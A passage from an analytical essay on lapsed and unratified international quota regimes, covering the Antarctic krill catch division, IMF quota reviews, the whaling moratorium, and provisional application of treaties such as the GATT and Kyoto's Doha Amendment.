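When the members met again in October 2025, they had a season's evidence of the lapse's effects. CCAMLR's report of the meeting records that the Scientific Committee urged an interim division of the catch. Several members drafted proposals that would have raised the limit for Subarea 48.1, spread that catch over smaller units and over the seasons, and kept the old division in the other three subareas. The proposals differed mainly on whether to raise the overall limit of 620,000 tonnes and whether to close some areas to fishing.

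The members could not agree on these proposals or on reinstating 51-07. China called the old measure outdated and said its repeated renewal had been a "pointless delay" that weakened everyone's willingness to adopt something better. Chile refused any increase in the total without the protected area. Korea wanted an agreed division, stronger monitoring and a commitment to work towards the protected area before any increase. Australia regretted the lack of a division but counted the unchanged trigger level as a success, because members had refused to raise it without safeguards.

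In April 2026 the head of Aker BioMarine, a Norwegian krill company, said he hoped the next meeting would bring "the decisions we need now in October 2026" (De Augustinis, *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*, 2026). China and Norway were both adding vessels. On 12 August 2026 the fishery closed early for a second time (The Fish Site, *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026*, 2026). Catches had again concentrated north of the Antarctic Peninsula and around the South Orkney Islands (The New Indian Express, *Antarctic krill fishing*, 2026).

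Tina Schoolmeester, the lead author of a study of krill management, told the newspaper that "the system is working", since fishing stops at the trigger level. The head of Aker QRILL, whose vessels catch more krill than any other company's, said much the same. They are right about the total catch, but Schoolmeester also warned that fleets now take more krill in less time and in fewer areas, which 51-07 was meant to prevent.

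The meeting of 19 to 30 October 2026 ended as the previous two had. Norway proposed a higher catch but failed to win consensus, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026). China and Russia again blocked the protected area off the Peninsula. Members also failed to agree on how to divide the 620,000 tonnes, Fishnews reported, citing the Russian fisheries institute. Many members will continue talks on the protected area between meetings. The season beginning on 1 December 2026 will be the third without a division.

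The same commission has had a messier lapse in a smaller fishery. Since the 2021/22 season it has had no catch measure for Patagonian toothfish, a valuable deep-water species, around South Georgia, because Russia refused consensus. Vessels still fished there in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Russian scientists treated the resulting data as the product of illegal fishing, and the UK answered that members had never agreed that the fishing was illegal. Members could not agree whether the absence of a toothfish measure left the waters open or closed, whereas everybody knew which krill limit remained.

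### Did the threat of a lapse force a deal?

In the coffee talks, the threat of quotas lapsing probably put the most pressure on the smaller exporters, which could not supply the missing American or Brazilian consent. Traders were predicting a fall in prices before the final session, but the two holdouts probably had less to fear. The United States stood to get cheaper coffee. Brazil stood to lose revenue per bag, but as the largest producer it could hope to sell more bags once the limits were gone. This unequal pressure weakens the usual argument for letting quotas lapse, which is that governments will fear the outcome and settle in time.

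The krill negotiations show a similar imbalance. The states that most feared the end of 51-07 were those that wanted more protection, and they made a concession after it lapsed. In 2025 most members said they would accept an interim division without the protected area, although they had previously insisted on dealing with the two together, but this did not produce a deal. New Zealand complained that one member would accept a division only with large catch increases and without adequate protection. China blamed members that still tied fishing rules to the protected area.

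The surviving trigger level works in the opposite direction, because the fishing states lose several months of fishing a year under it. Any member can block an increase or a new division. Each side can therefore keep the part of the fallback it prefers, which may explain why two early closures have not broken the deadlock. Events since the renewals stopped have so far given little support to China's claim that renewals weaken the will to negotiate.

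Looking only at regimes that lapsed makes deadlines seem less useful than they are, because it leaves out the cases where a deadline led to agreement. Coffee exporters and importers had agreed on new terms three times before 1989, and CCAMLR's members extended 51-07 six times under the same expiry clause. The krill extensions prolonged the old division, though, and produced no new terms. A proper test would count all the deadlines in many regimes, including those that governments met, and would separate the deadlines' effect from that of other disputes, such as those over outside sales in the coffee talks and the protected area in the krill talks.

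Unlike the expiry of New START, neither lapse threatened anyone's security. Governments could wait and see how much damage the race would do, and some expected to gain from it.

It may also be too early to judge the krill case. Two years after coffee's quota system first collapsed, in 1973, the coffee trade also had no quotas, but new ones took effect in 1980, according to Daily Coffee News' *A Brief History of Coffee Price Volatility in the Modern Era* (2014).

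## What happens when old quotas stay in force until a new deal takes effect?

The krill trigger level stayed in force through the deadlock at CCAMLR because its text has no end date. IMF quotas have no end date either. The Fund's governors review them at least every five years, but if a review ends without agreement, or too few members accept the agreed changes, each member's payments, votes and borrowing limits still depend on its old quota.

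IMF quotas differ from catch limits and warhead limits because they set contributions and votes rather than restrain a harmful activity. No member can overshoot its quota, and no race begins if members fail to revise the figures. The IMF case can therefore show how a rollover affects bargaining, but it offers little evidence on whether a rollover can hold a total down. The ban on commercial whaling, a quota of zero that has stood for forty years, is better evidence on that question.

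### How one member can block a change

An increase in IMF quotas needs two rounds of approval. The governors first adopt a resolution with 85 per cent of the votes, and each member then consents in writing to its own new quota. According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), no member's quota changes under the latest increase until members with at least 85 per cent of total quotas have consented.

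The United States has roughly 16 per cent of the votes, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions*, so it can block any decision that needs 85 per cent. The consent threshold counts quotas instead of votes, which makes the American position slightly stronger. Every member gets some basic votes in addition to its quota-based votes, so small members have a larger share of the votes than of the quotas. Ethiopia, for example, has 0.06 per cent of the quotas and 0.09 per cent of the votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*). The United States has a larger share of the quotas than of the votes, above 16 per cent, so the other members cannot reach 85 per cent without it.

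American law also bars the executive branch from consenting to a change in the US quota until Congress authorises it. An administration can therefore support an increase at the Fund and then wait years for Congress to authorise it.

### The reform agreed in 2010

In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved the 14th General Review of Quotas, which would double total quotas and shift more than six percentage points of quota share to large emerging economies and other under-represented members. The package also included an amendment to the IMF's founding treaty, which needed acceptance by three fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes. Most members accepted it, but the US Congress did not act, and the old quotas stayed in force.

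The IMF's Executive Board, which runs the Fund day to day, kept extending the period for consent. On 17 December 2015, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015) proposed six more months because the deadline was two weeks away. Congress approved the reform the next day as part of a large spending act, and the new quotas took effect in January 2016.

IMF members that had not consented to their quota increases kept their old quotas while the others moved to the new ones, and the Board held the offer open. A June 2018 extension also covered increases from a review that had ended in 1998, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Periods for Consent to and Payment of Quota Increase* (2018). In the IMF's *Extension of the Periods for Consent to and Payment of Quota Increases* (2022), the staff proposed extending the periods by another year, to June 2023. In October 2025, two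 members had yet to accept the increases agreed in 2010.

Small latecomers like these do little harm to anyone else. The five-year wait before 2016 was more serious, because it denied the emerging economies votes that nearly all members, including the US administration, had agreed to give them.

### The increase agreed in 2023

The IMF's 15th quota review ended in 2020 with no increase. On 15 December 2023 its governors concluded the 16th, which would raise every member's quota by 50 per cent and the total from 476.4 billion to about 715 billion special drawing rights (SDR), the Fund's unit of account.

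All quotas rise in proportion, so no member loses any share. The Fund's lending capacity would not grow by half. Reuters journalists Lawder and Shalal put that capacity at $1 trillion and explained that the increase would let the Fund supply more of it from its own resources and rely less on borrowing. To reduce that borrowing, the resolution ties the increase to a cut in the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), under which 40 lenders, mostly governments and central banks, have standing commitments to lend to the Fund when it needs more money.

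The reform should have been easy to ratify. The US administration asked Congress to authorise it in the budget for fiscal year 2026 (US Treasury, *Treasury International Programs FY 2026 BIB*) and again a year later, when it put the budget cost at zero (US Treasury, *Treasury International Programs FY 2027 BIB*). Other governments promised to complete the remaining consents "with no further delay" in a joint statement issued before the Fund's 2026 spring meetings, which the Netherlands published through its official announcements service, Officiële bekendmakingen.

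Members originally had until 15 November 2024 to consent, according to the IMF paper that proposed the first extension. The Board has extended the deadline by six months four times, each time about a week before it expired.

| Executive Board decision | New deadline | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | 15 May 2025 | IMF, March 2025 |
| 9 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 | IMF, May 2025 |
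| 7 November 2025 | 15 May 2026 | IMF, November 2025 |
| 8 May 2026 | 15 November 2026 | IMF, May 2026 |

By 30 April 2025, 109 members with 70.22% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). By 29 October, the total had risen to 132 members with 72.78%. The 23 additional members added only 2.56 percentage points because most of them were small. China, Japan, Germany, France and the UK had already consented. The United States, Italy, Mexico and Argentina had not. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela were unable to consent at that stage.

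The reform was still 12.22 percentage points short of the required 85 per cent. The 59 members that had not signed held 27.22 per cent between them, but even if all of them except the United States had signed, the total would have stayed below 84 per cent.

As far as the public record shows up to mid-October, neither of the 2026 deadlines brought American consent to the quota increase closer. In April, Kristalina Georgieva, the Fund's managing director, said she was optimistic Congress would approve the increase that year. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a draft amendment to the annual defence bill that would end the authority for about SDR 9.2 billion of American lending to the Fund once the NAB cut took effect, but no earlier than the quota increase. On 14 October, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that his government was still working to secure congressional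 approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

That left a month until the 15 November deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026) explains that a stopgap law funds the US government until 11 December. The next big spending act, the kind of law that carried the 2010 reform, was therefore likely to come after the deadline. A fifth extension looked much more likely than American consent. By 15 November, the wait will have lasted almost three years.

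### How the Fund keeps a delayed deal alive

The deadline that the Board keeps extending applies to the new quotas. If it passed without an extension, the old quotas would stay in force, the offer of new ones would expire, and the governors would presumably need another 85 per cent vote to revive it. A member that wanted to block the reform could then do so by letting the time run out.

The Fund's rules allow a simple majority of the votes cast to extend the period, so the United States cannot defeat an extension alone, although it can hold up the increase itself. The staff submitted the November 2025 extension for approval on a "lapse of time" basis, so it would pass without a meeting unless a director asked for one. Extending the krill division, by contrast, needed consensus.

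Temporary loans from individual governments and central banks help the Fund manage the delay. In March 2024 the Board approved arrangements to extend these bilateral borrowing agreements beyond the end of 2024. By late October 2025, 36 lenders with 85.97 per cent of the commitments had completed the extension. Six others had not yet ratified theirs, which had reduced the Fund's lending capacity by about 2 per cent.

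Seven of the 36 lenders agreed to continue until the quota increase can take effect, but the other 29 will stop on 31 December 2027 at the latest. If Congress is still undecided in late 2027, the Fund will have to ask those 29 again. This date could put more pressure on the United States than any of the consent deadlines has, unless everyone expects the lenders to agree.

The third device deals with lenders that fail to approve the NAB cut. If lenders with 90 per cent of total commitments consent, the Fund drops the proposed change for any lender that has not consented by the deadline. That lender keeps its old commitment, and the cut can take effect for the rest. A small lender with a slow parliament therefore cannot hold up the whole package.

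The device does not help against a large holdout. In October 2025, 38 of the 40 lenders had consented, but they held only 83.90% of the commitments. The United States, one of the two that had not consented, held most of the remaining 16.10%. Linking the quota increase to the loans also gave Japan the power to block the package. Japan has only 6.47% of the quotas, too little to block an increase by itself, but it has 18.39% of the NAB. Japan did consent, but each part linked into a package deal still brings its own vetoes.

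These devices protect the reform and the Fund's finances, but they also remove most of the harm of waiting. Georgieva spoke in April 2026 of a "big cushion" of resources, and Bessent wrote in October that the Fund "has sufficient resources to accomplish its mission". A legislator who hears this has no urgent reason to vote. Bargaining models would predict delay when failure does the parties little harm, but the likelier cause here is a crowded legislative calendar, since the administration asks for nothing in return for its consent.

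### A zero quota for whales

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits for its member states. In 1982 the members voted to reduce the limits on commercial hunting of large whales to zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The text provided for a comprehensive scientific assessment by 1990, after which the members would consider other limits. But the zero limits have no end date, and changing them takes three quarters of the votes cast. No proposal to raise them has ever reached that majority, so what many governments could see as a pause has become a lasting ban.

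When the cap is zero, members have no shares to divide, so they argue about whether to allow any commercial catch at all. Compromise on that question is hard.

The whaling convention lets a member object to a new limit within a set period, and the limit then does not bind that member. Norway objected to the limit, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and has kept its seat and vote in the Commission. IMF members that are late to accept a quota increase use a similar right when they keep their old quotas. Refusing an IMF increase mainly limits a country's own votes and access to loans, whereas a country that refuses a whaling limit takes whales that the limit was meant to protect.

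At the Commission's 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan proposed creating a committee on sustainable whaling and replacing the three-quarters voting requirement with a simple majority, reports Gazeta's *Proposta que abria espaço pra liberação da caça de baleias é barrada*. The members voted the package down. Fábia Luna, a Brazilian government scientist, said that accepting it would have given Japan an opening at later meetings to bring in more countries to vote with it. She had grounds to worry, because in 2006 a non-binding declaration that called the moratorium no longer necessary had passed by a single vote. Under a simple majority rule, the moratorium would probably have depended on which small states attended.

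Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It also gave up its Antarctic hunts, which it had justified as scientific research, so the commercial catch at least partly replaced the Antarctic one.

At the International Whaling Commission's latest meeting, held in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that offered a path back to commercial hunting. It was dropped on the last day without a vote, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026). Conservation groups say in *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda* (Presseportal) that two earlier resolutions by the same government also found no support.

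The three-quarters rule also restrains the ban's supporters. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the late 1990s. In Hobart their proposal fell four votes short, according to *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, a report by the German news agency dpa in the Rhein-Zeitung. Greenpeace complained that supporters such as Finland and Luxembourg had stayed away, though those two votes would not have been enough. Each side can block the other's changes, so the limits of the 1980s remain in force.

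The members can still work together on other matters. In Hobart they adopted resolutions on stranded whales and collisions with ships. The UK's environment ministry, Defra, reports in *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* that the Commission's Conservation Committee has doubled its active management plans to ten under British leadership.

The cap has failed every year as a strict zero, but it has probably helped to keep whaling small. Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt commercially, and hunters have killed more than 45,000 whales since 1986, according to *IWC70 Hobart 2026* (Jennifer D., 2026). That figure comes from a small French news site and is best treated as rough. It works out at about 1,100 a year, compared with tens of thousands a year in the early 1960s. The cap may not explain all of this drop, because demand for whale products also fell and many stocks were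 already too depleted to support large fleets.

### Stability, frozen shares and exit

The old rules kept both the IMF and the International Whaling Commission working through long disagreements. The IMF always had quotas in force, even during the five-year wait for Congress, and could keep lending. The whaling ban stayed in force after one of the main states it was meant to restrain left. Coffee export quotas had no such fallback and ended in 1989.

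Keeping old quotas in force freezes each member's share. China's quota is 6.40% of the IMF total, slightly less than Japan's, though China's economy is now several times larger. Brazil wants a redistribution of votes, and the members with the most power do not want to give ground, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos, mas também precisam* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The 16th review leaves the question to the 17th, and the report adds that members can move on to the 17th only after they have approved the current increase. One legislature's delay in approving that increase, which does not reduce any member's share, therefore also postpones the debate over whose share should fall.

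The argument over realigning quota shares will be harder. In April 2026 the Fund's ministerial committee set out principles for it (IMF 2026). Reform should be "pragmatic, gradual, transparent, inclusive, widely acceptable", and changes in shares should better reflect members' relative positions while protecting the poorest. Any country that would lose votes can cite "gradual" and "widely acceptable" in its defence. Bessent wants a new quota formula before any realignment, so members would have to agree on both the formula and the resulting shares. Models of inertia, in which players resist changes they may be unable to undo, suggest that members will move slowly.

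Reducing the old quotas while they stay in force would take away some of the advantage that members get from outdated shares. But cutting IMF quotas would also shrink the resources the Fund lends to countries in crisis, including many that had no part in the delay.

So far, dissatisfied members have mostly stayed in the Fund. Brazil, China and India all consented to the 16th increase although they wanted more. Members probably stay because even an outdated quota gives them votes and access to loans, which they would lose by leaving. The zero quota gives a state that wants to hunt whales no comparable benefit. Japan could catch whales lawfully in its own waters only by leaving, and it lost little by doing so.

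Norway's right to object probably helped keep it in the International Whaling Commission, which is a benefit because members report and argue with each other. But the same right left a permanent gap in the cap, and many more countries would have objected if the activity had been more valuable than whaling.

Japan still has influence in the Commission after leaving it. Conservation groups say that it has built an alliance of African and Caribbean states that now defend its interests there. In 2024, when asked about a possible exchange of favours, Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner pointed to more than $200 million of Japanese support over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?" These groups campaign against whaling, but the remark is consistent with their account. A former member that is no longer bound by existing restrictions can still use its allies to help block new ones.

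A US withdrawal would matter more to the Fund than any other member's. President Trump withdrew the United States from 66 international bodies early in his second term but kept it in the IMF. GZERO Media attributes the decision to stay partly to the influence that the veto brings, and it reports that the Fund has scaled back its work on climate and gender under American pressure. Nobody has shown that these changes were connected to the quota vote, though officials who need Congress's approval have a reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. The frozen division of votes that Brazil objects to also helps keep the largest contributor in the Fund. Redistributing enough votes to end the veto would stop the United States from blocking a new deal, but it might also lead the country to leave.

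## Can a new deal apply before it is ratified?

The IMF's larger quotas cannot take effect until members holding 85 per cent of total quotas consent. States can sometimes avoid such a wait by applying the agreed text provisionally. The parties to the Kyoto Protocol allowed this in December 2012, about three weeks before their first emission limits expired and years before the next ones were ratified. Apparently no state used the option, and the governments that kept to the new limits relied mainly on their own laws.

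### What Article 25 allows

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows consenting states to apply a whole treaty or only part of it, such as the limits for the next period, without waiting for any ratifications. They can agree to this in the treaty itself or "in some other manner".

Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application for itself by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. Article 25 sets no notice period, whereas Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol took effect a year after its notice. Bodansky (2011), in *W[h]ither the Kyoto Protocol?* treats this freedom to leave as an important difference between provisional application and entry into force. In a quota regime, a state could drop its limit at once, but only by declaring that it would not join the new agreement.

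Provisional application is legally binding while it lasts. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Vienna Convention, took this view in 1966 and set out the details in a guide completed in 2021. Under the guide, a state that breaks a provisionally applied treaty is responsible for the breach, as it would be with a treaty in force. Ending provisional application does not normally cancel rights and duties that have already arisen. The guide itself is not binding, but it followed years of study by a special rapporteur.

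Under the guide, states can also agree to provisional application through a resolution of an international organisation or conference, if the resolution reflects their agreement. In 2010 the UNFCCC secretariat found few examples of this, since most states had put the clause in the treaty itself or in a separate protocol. More recently, in December 2024, members of the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects trade and investment in energy, adopted amendments together with a decision to apply them provisionally. Under such a decision, a state that wants to stay out has to say so. Liechtenstein did this in February 2025, declaring that it could not accept provisional application, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Declaration by the Principality of Liechtenstein* (2025).

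States have often used provisional application to close a gap between two agreements, as they did between the 1994 tropical timber agreement and its predecessor. The 2001 International Coffee Agreement, which no longer had export quotas, could enter into force provisionally if too few members had ratified it by a set date. Drafters of a quota regime could copy that clause, so that if ratification were slow, the new agreement would apply provisionally without another round of talks.

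### The domestic-law proviso

Many governments cannot promise to apply a treaty before their parliaments approve it. The 1994 Energy Charter Treaty dealt with this by requiring each signatory to apply it provisionally only as far as this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". This condition makes it easier for governments to sign, but it leaves each party unsure what the others have accepted.

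Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, never ratified it, and announced in 2009 that it would not become a party. In 2014 former shareholders of the oil company Yukos won awards of about $50 billion against Russia under the provisionally applied treaty. A Dutch court set the awards aside in 2016 because it found the treaty's arbitration clause inconsistent with Russian law, but an appeal court reinstated them in 2020. A quota regime would need to know much sooner whether a state's limit applied.

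Domestic rules also vary widely. Belarus requires its authorities to carry out a provisionally applied treaty as if it were in force, according to a United Nations collection of national practice. Other governments may need new legislation before they can apply a treaty provisionally, in which case provisional application saves little time. The UNFCCC secretariat warned that such domestic requirements could leave it unclear whether and when the second Kyoto period had started within a given state.

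### The GATT, 1948 to 1995

The longest-lasting example of provisional application is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. Eight governments, including the United States and the UK, began to apply it provisionally on 1 January 1948, and others soon followed. They expected a permanent trade organisation to replace it, but in 1950 the Truman administration gave up seeking approval for that organisation from Congress. Members kept applying the GATT provisionally until they ended it at the close of 1995, a year after the World Trade Organization began work.

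The arrangement worked partly because Congress had already authorised the US president to cut tariffs by agreement, so the main bargain needed no further vote. Another part of the GATT applied only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation", which let members keep older laws that broke its rules. For three decades the United States used this exemption to put extra duties on subsidised imports without first showing that they had harmed an American industry.

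Members could leave the GATT on 60 days' notice, yet it grew for decades because they valued access to each other's markets. Its exemptions for older domestic laws were tolerable because it did not divide a fixed total. In a quota regime, each such exemption would add to the total that the cap is meant to limit.

### Four ways to avoid the Kyoto gap

The first Kyoto limits were due to expire on 31 December 2012. In August 2011 Bodansky saw virtually no chance that enough states could ratify new ones by then. The UNFCCC secretariat had already examined how the parties might avoid a gap between the old limits and the new.

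One way to apply a new deal without waiting for ratification was to change the amendment procedure. Amendments to the Kyoto Protocol are opt-in, so they bind only the states that formally accept them, and only once three quarters of the parties have done so. Under an opt-out procedure, an amendment takes effect after a set time for every state that has not objected, so opponents have to act instead of supporters. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals uses an opt-out procedure, and the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants lets each state choose between the two when it joins. Some Kyoto parties proposed that new limits should take effect six months after the UN circulated them, except for states that refused. Another proposal would have allowed adoption by a four-fifths majority if consensus failed.

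The parties could introduce a faster procedure only by using the slow one. The new procedure would also have applied only to the states that accepted it, so two sets of rules would have operated at once. The secretariat suggested adopting the procedural change in 2010 and the new limits in 2011, in the hope that the change would be in force by then, but it thought the reform more relevant to later periods. Drafters who want an opt-out rule therefore need to include it from the start. An opt-out rule also makes it easy for a state to escape its limit, as Norway did with the whaling ban.

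The parties could also have extended the old limits for a short time, for example until 2014. This too would have needed an amendment, but states could have applied it provisionally. The secretariat thought that old targets might fit existing national laws more easily than new ones.

The weakest option was a purely political decision, though Bodansky thought it might come close to a legal commitment in practice. The Kyoto parties had never adopted the amendment needed to make the penalties for missing a target binding, and a state applying a legal target provisionally could leave at any time. States might even accept stricter targets if they were only political. But he also noted that ratification forces a government to win support at home and gives it more to lose by breaking its word.

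By May 2012 the negotiators were working from a one-page list, UNFCCC's *Options*, which included provisional application, unilateral declarations and ordinary ratification, perhaps with retrospective effect. Only the small island states had drafted text for provisional application. They wanted a decision that "each Party will provisionally apply" the new limits from 1 January 2013, with the same exception for conflicts with domestic law as in the Energy Charter Treaty.

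### What the parties decided in Doha

The parties adopted the Doha Amendment on 8 December 2012. It set targets for 37 states and the European Union for a second period, from 2013 to 2020, to cut their combined emissions to at least 18 per cent below the 1990 level. The accompanying decision, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), covered the period before ratification. In paragraph 5, the parties recognised that they "may provisionally apply the amendment" and asked those that did so to notify the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records. Under paragraph 6, the others would implement their commitments from 1 January 2013 "in a manner consistent with their national legislation or domestic processes".

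The small island states had asked for provisional application by every party, limited only by domestic law. The Doha decision made it voluntary under paragraph 5 and gave parties that declined it a softer duty under paragraph 6. That duty required little of a state whose domestic law set no limit, and a government could meet it without asking its parliament for anything. This is probably why no party used paragraph 5.

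The UN repeated the offer when it circulated the amendment in its *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2012), and the climate secretariat did so again in November 2013. Neither the UN's official treaty record, *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020), nor the Dutch Treaty Database's *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* lists any notice of provisional application. Both records consist mainly of acceptances and declarations, so they may omit one. But the UN's treaty office circulates such notices when it receives them, and a government that had sent one would have had little reason to hide it.

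Ratification was slow. The amendment needed 144 acceptances, but by November 2013 only Barbados, Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates had accepted it, according to UNFCCC's *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2013). The number rose to 11 by August 2014, according to IISD (2014), a Canadian research institute that follows UN negotiations, and to 80 three years later, according to IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 80 Ratifications* (2017). The UK presented the amendment to its parliament in June 2015 and accepted it in November 2017. Italy accepted it in 2016 but declared that its obligations would begin only when the EU and all its members had accepted it too. Poland, the last of them, did so in September 2018.

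By then every state with a target that was ever going to accept had done so. The amendment was still delayed two more years, because the threshold counted all the parties to the Protocol, most of which had no targets. Even if all 37 states with targets had accepted, at least 107 of the 144 acceptances would have had to come from states without them. Those states had little reason to hurry, though they were not refusing. If the threshold had counted only states with targets, it would have been met much sooner.

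Jamaica accepted the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol on 1 October 2020, and Nigeria completed the 144 acceptances required on 2 October. The amendment entered into force 90 days later, on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period its limits covered.

The Doha Amendment also contained a fast procedure for tightening a target. If a state proposed a stricter target for itself, the change would count as adopted unless more than three quarters of the parties voting objected. But because this procedure was part of the amendment, it too took effect only on the last day of the period.

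### What a gap would end and what would survive

Without a bridging decision by the parties, the new limits would have had no force for eight years. Bodansky and the UNFCCC secretariat had both analyzed how a gap would affect the Protocol. They agreed that the targets would end but disagreed about what would happen to much of the Protocol's machinery.

| Part of the Protocol | UNFCCC secretariat, 2010 | Bodansky, 2011 |
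|---|---|---|
| Emission targets and new allowances | End | End |
| Duty to run a national system for estimating emissions | Doubtful | Continues |
| National registries, which record each state's allowances | Unclear once the first period's accounts close | Largely without effect |
| Extra annual reporting to check the targets | Arguably ends | Ends |
| Clean Development Mechanism, which credits emission cuts in developing countries | Depends on how lawyers read its purpose | Continues |
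| Compliance Committee | Could continue, with fewer duties to enforce | Continues |
| General climate duties and finance for developing countries | Continue | Continue |

The disagreement is about whether an institution ends when its main purpose does. The secretariat reasoned that national systems exist partly to help states meet their targets, so without targets the duty to run one becomes doubtful. Bodansky called this reasoning unclear, since the text of the duty mentions no period. His reading seems stronger, because the drafters expressly tied some provisions to the targets but not others, and lawyers normally give effect to such differences. For the Clean Development Mechanism, he could also cite a second purpose in the text, helping developing countries achieve sustainable development.

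The secretariat identified a more serious problem with enforcement. A state that exceeded its target in the first period was supposed to lose allowances in the second, but nobody could deduct them until the second period had begun. A gap between the periods would have postponed the penalty and left the state less time to recover from it. Fisheries that deduct an overshoot from the next year's quota have the same problem if no quota is set for that year.

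The Doha meeting settled most of these questions by decision. It confirmed that states could keep using the Clean Development Mechanism, and it required every state with a target to report the data for calculating its allowance by April 2015 and to keep submitting annual inventories with the extra information. Kollmuss (2013) pointed out in *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*, written for the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, that such decisions take effect at once, while an amendment must wait for ratification. Monitoring could therefore continue without any ratified limits. Some of the trading rules still depended on ratification, because a state could count project credits towards its second-period target only after the amendment had entered into force for it.

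### What held from 2013 to 2020

The EU is the best example of domestic law putting a new target into effect before ratification. Before the Doha meeting, it had already legislated to cut emissions to 20 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020. Its 28 member states and Iceland agreed to fulfil their Kyoto targets jointly. When the EU accepted the amendment in December 2017, it declared that the binding laws needed to implement it were "already in force". Companies in the EU's emissions trading system had to hold permits under EU law whatever the status of the treaty.

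The EU's emissions stayed within the limit. In 2013 Kollmuss expected the EU to emit about 4.71 billion tonnes a year during the second period, slightly more than its yearly allowance of 4.62 billion, but by the middle of the decade emissions were more than 20 per cent below the 1990 level. This is weaker evidence for the bridge than it looks, because the EU had chosen the target for itself before it became a Kyoto limit, and the economic crisis had already cut emissions sharply. The Kyoto years show that a state can keep to an unratified limit that matches its own plans, but not that domestic law would hold a state to a limit it had come to regret.

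Australia shows how domestic law that stands in for an unratified deal can weaken. It took on a target in Doha, but in 2014 a new government repealed its carbon price, the main law for cutting emissions. Australia still accepted the amendment two years later. Its target was mild, 0.5 per cent below the 1990 level, so the repeal did not force it to abandon the target. But if the law had enforced a much stricter limit, no treaty in force would have stopped parliament from repealing it.

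### Unused allowances

According to Kollmuss, the first period had left a surplus of more than 13 billion tonnes of unused allowances, about twice the yearly emissions of all the states that took second-period targets. Much of it belonged to Russia (5.8 billion) and Ukraine (2.6 billion). Both countries' emissions had fallen steeply after the Soviet collapse, before negotiators set their targets relative to 1990 levels. Kyoto's rules let states carry unused allowances into the next period. If states had used all of them, those with new targets could have met their targets without further cuts until well after 2020.

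The Doha meeting left the carry-over in place but restricted its use. A state could draw on its own old units only if its emissions exceeded its new allowance, and could buy units from others only up to 2 per cent of its first-period allowance. States without a second-period target, such as Russia, could not sell to those that had one. The EU agreed on its own position only in the second week, because Poland, which held 0.8 billion units, opposed tighter rules.

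Six states, including Japan, Norway and Australia, added political declarations that they would not buy or use other states' old units. EU law already barred old units from counting towards the EU's own target. Since these states and the EU were the likely buyers, their own choices did more than the 2 per cent limit to keep the surplus out of the market.

To prevent new surpluses, the Doha Amendment also cancelled any part of a state's allowance that exceeded its average emissions in 2008 to 2010. This rule hit three former Soviet republics hardest. Ukraine's target would have allowed it about 707 million tonnes a year, but it had emitted only about 390 million. It stood to lose some 2.5 billion units over the eight years, and it stated in the amendment that it would not accept any cancellation of its "legitimately acquired sovereign property". Kazakhstan asked the other parties to clarify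 the rule, according to UNFCCC's *Request from Kazakhstan for clarification of the text of Article 3* (2013), and Belarus threatened to pull out.

None of the three has accepted the amendment. The NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore counted 148 parties to it in April 2026, and the three are not on the Dutch list. On Kollmuss's figures, they produced about 12 per cent of the emissions of the states with second-period targets. Although their case began as a ratification gap, withholding acceptance let them reject a division of allowances they disliked.

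### Where there is no text to apply

Provisional application could not set a limit for states that had refused a new target. In the Doha table of limits, the second-period column is blank for Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Russia. Canada had given notice of withdrawal a year earlier and left the Protocol two weeks before the first period ended. Japan and Russia had announced in December 2010 that they would not take on a second target. New Zealand promised a target under the parent climate convention instead, and in 2015 it accepted the amendment without a limit of its own. After their old limits lapsed, the four states had only voluntary pledges.

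If the other members are willing, they can apply a new deal provisionally without the holdout. In 2009 a reform of the European Court of Human Rights was blocked because Russia alone had not ratified it. In May the members agreed in Madrid to apply parts of the reform provisionally to the states that consented. A United Nations study of provisional application lists this agreement among its examples. The court could then use a faster procedure for those states and the old one for Russia. A cap is harder to apply to only some members, because a single holdout with a large share can exceed it.

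The Kyoto parties also spent years without a text they could have applied provisionally. They opened talks on a second period in 2005. The EU would accept new limits only as part of a wider agreement that included the United States and China, while China and India wanted limits for developed countries alone. In Durban in December 2011, the parties agreed to negotiate a new global agreement by 2015 and to start a second Kyoto period in 2013. They had not yet decided whether that period would end in 2017 or 2020, and they did not settle the individual targets until they met in Doha.

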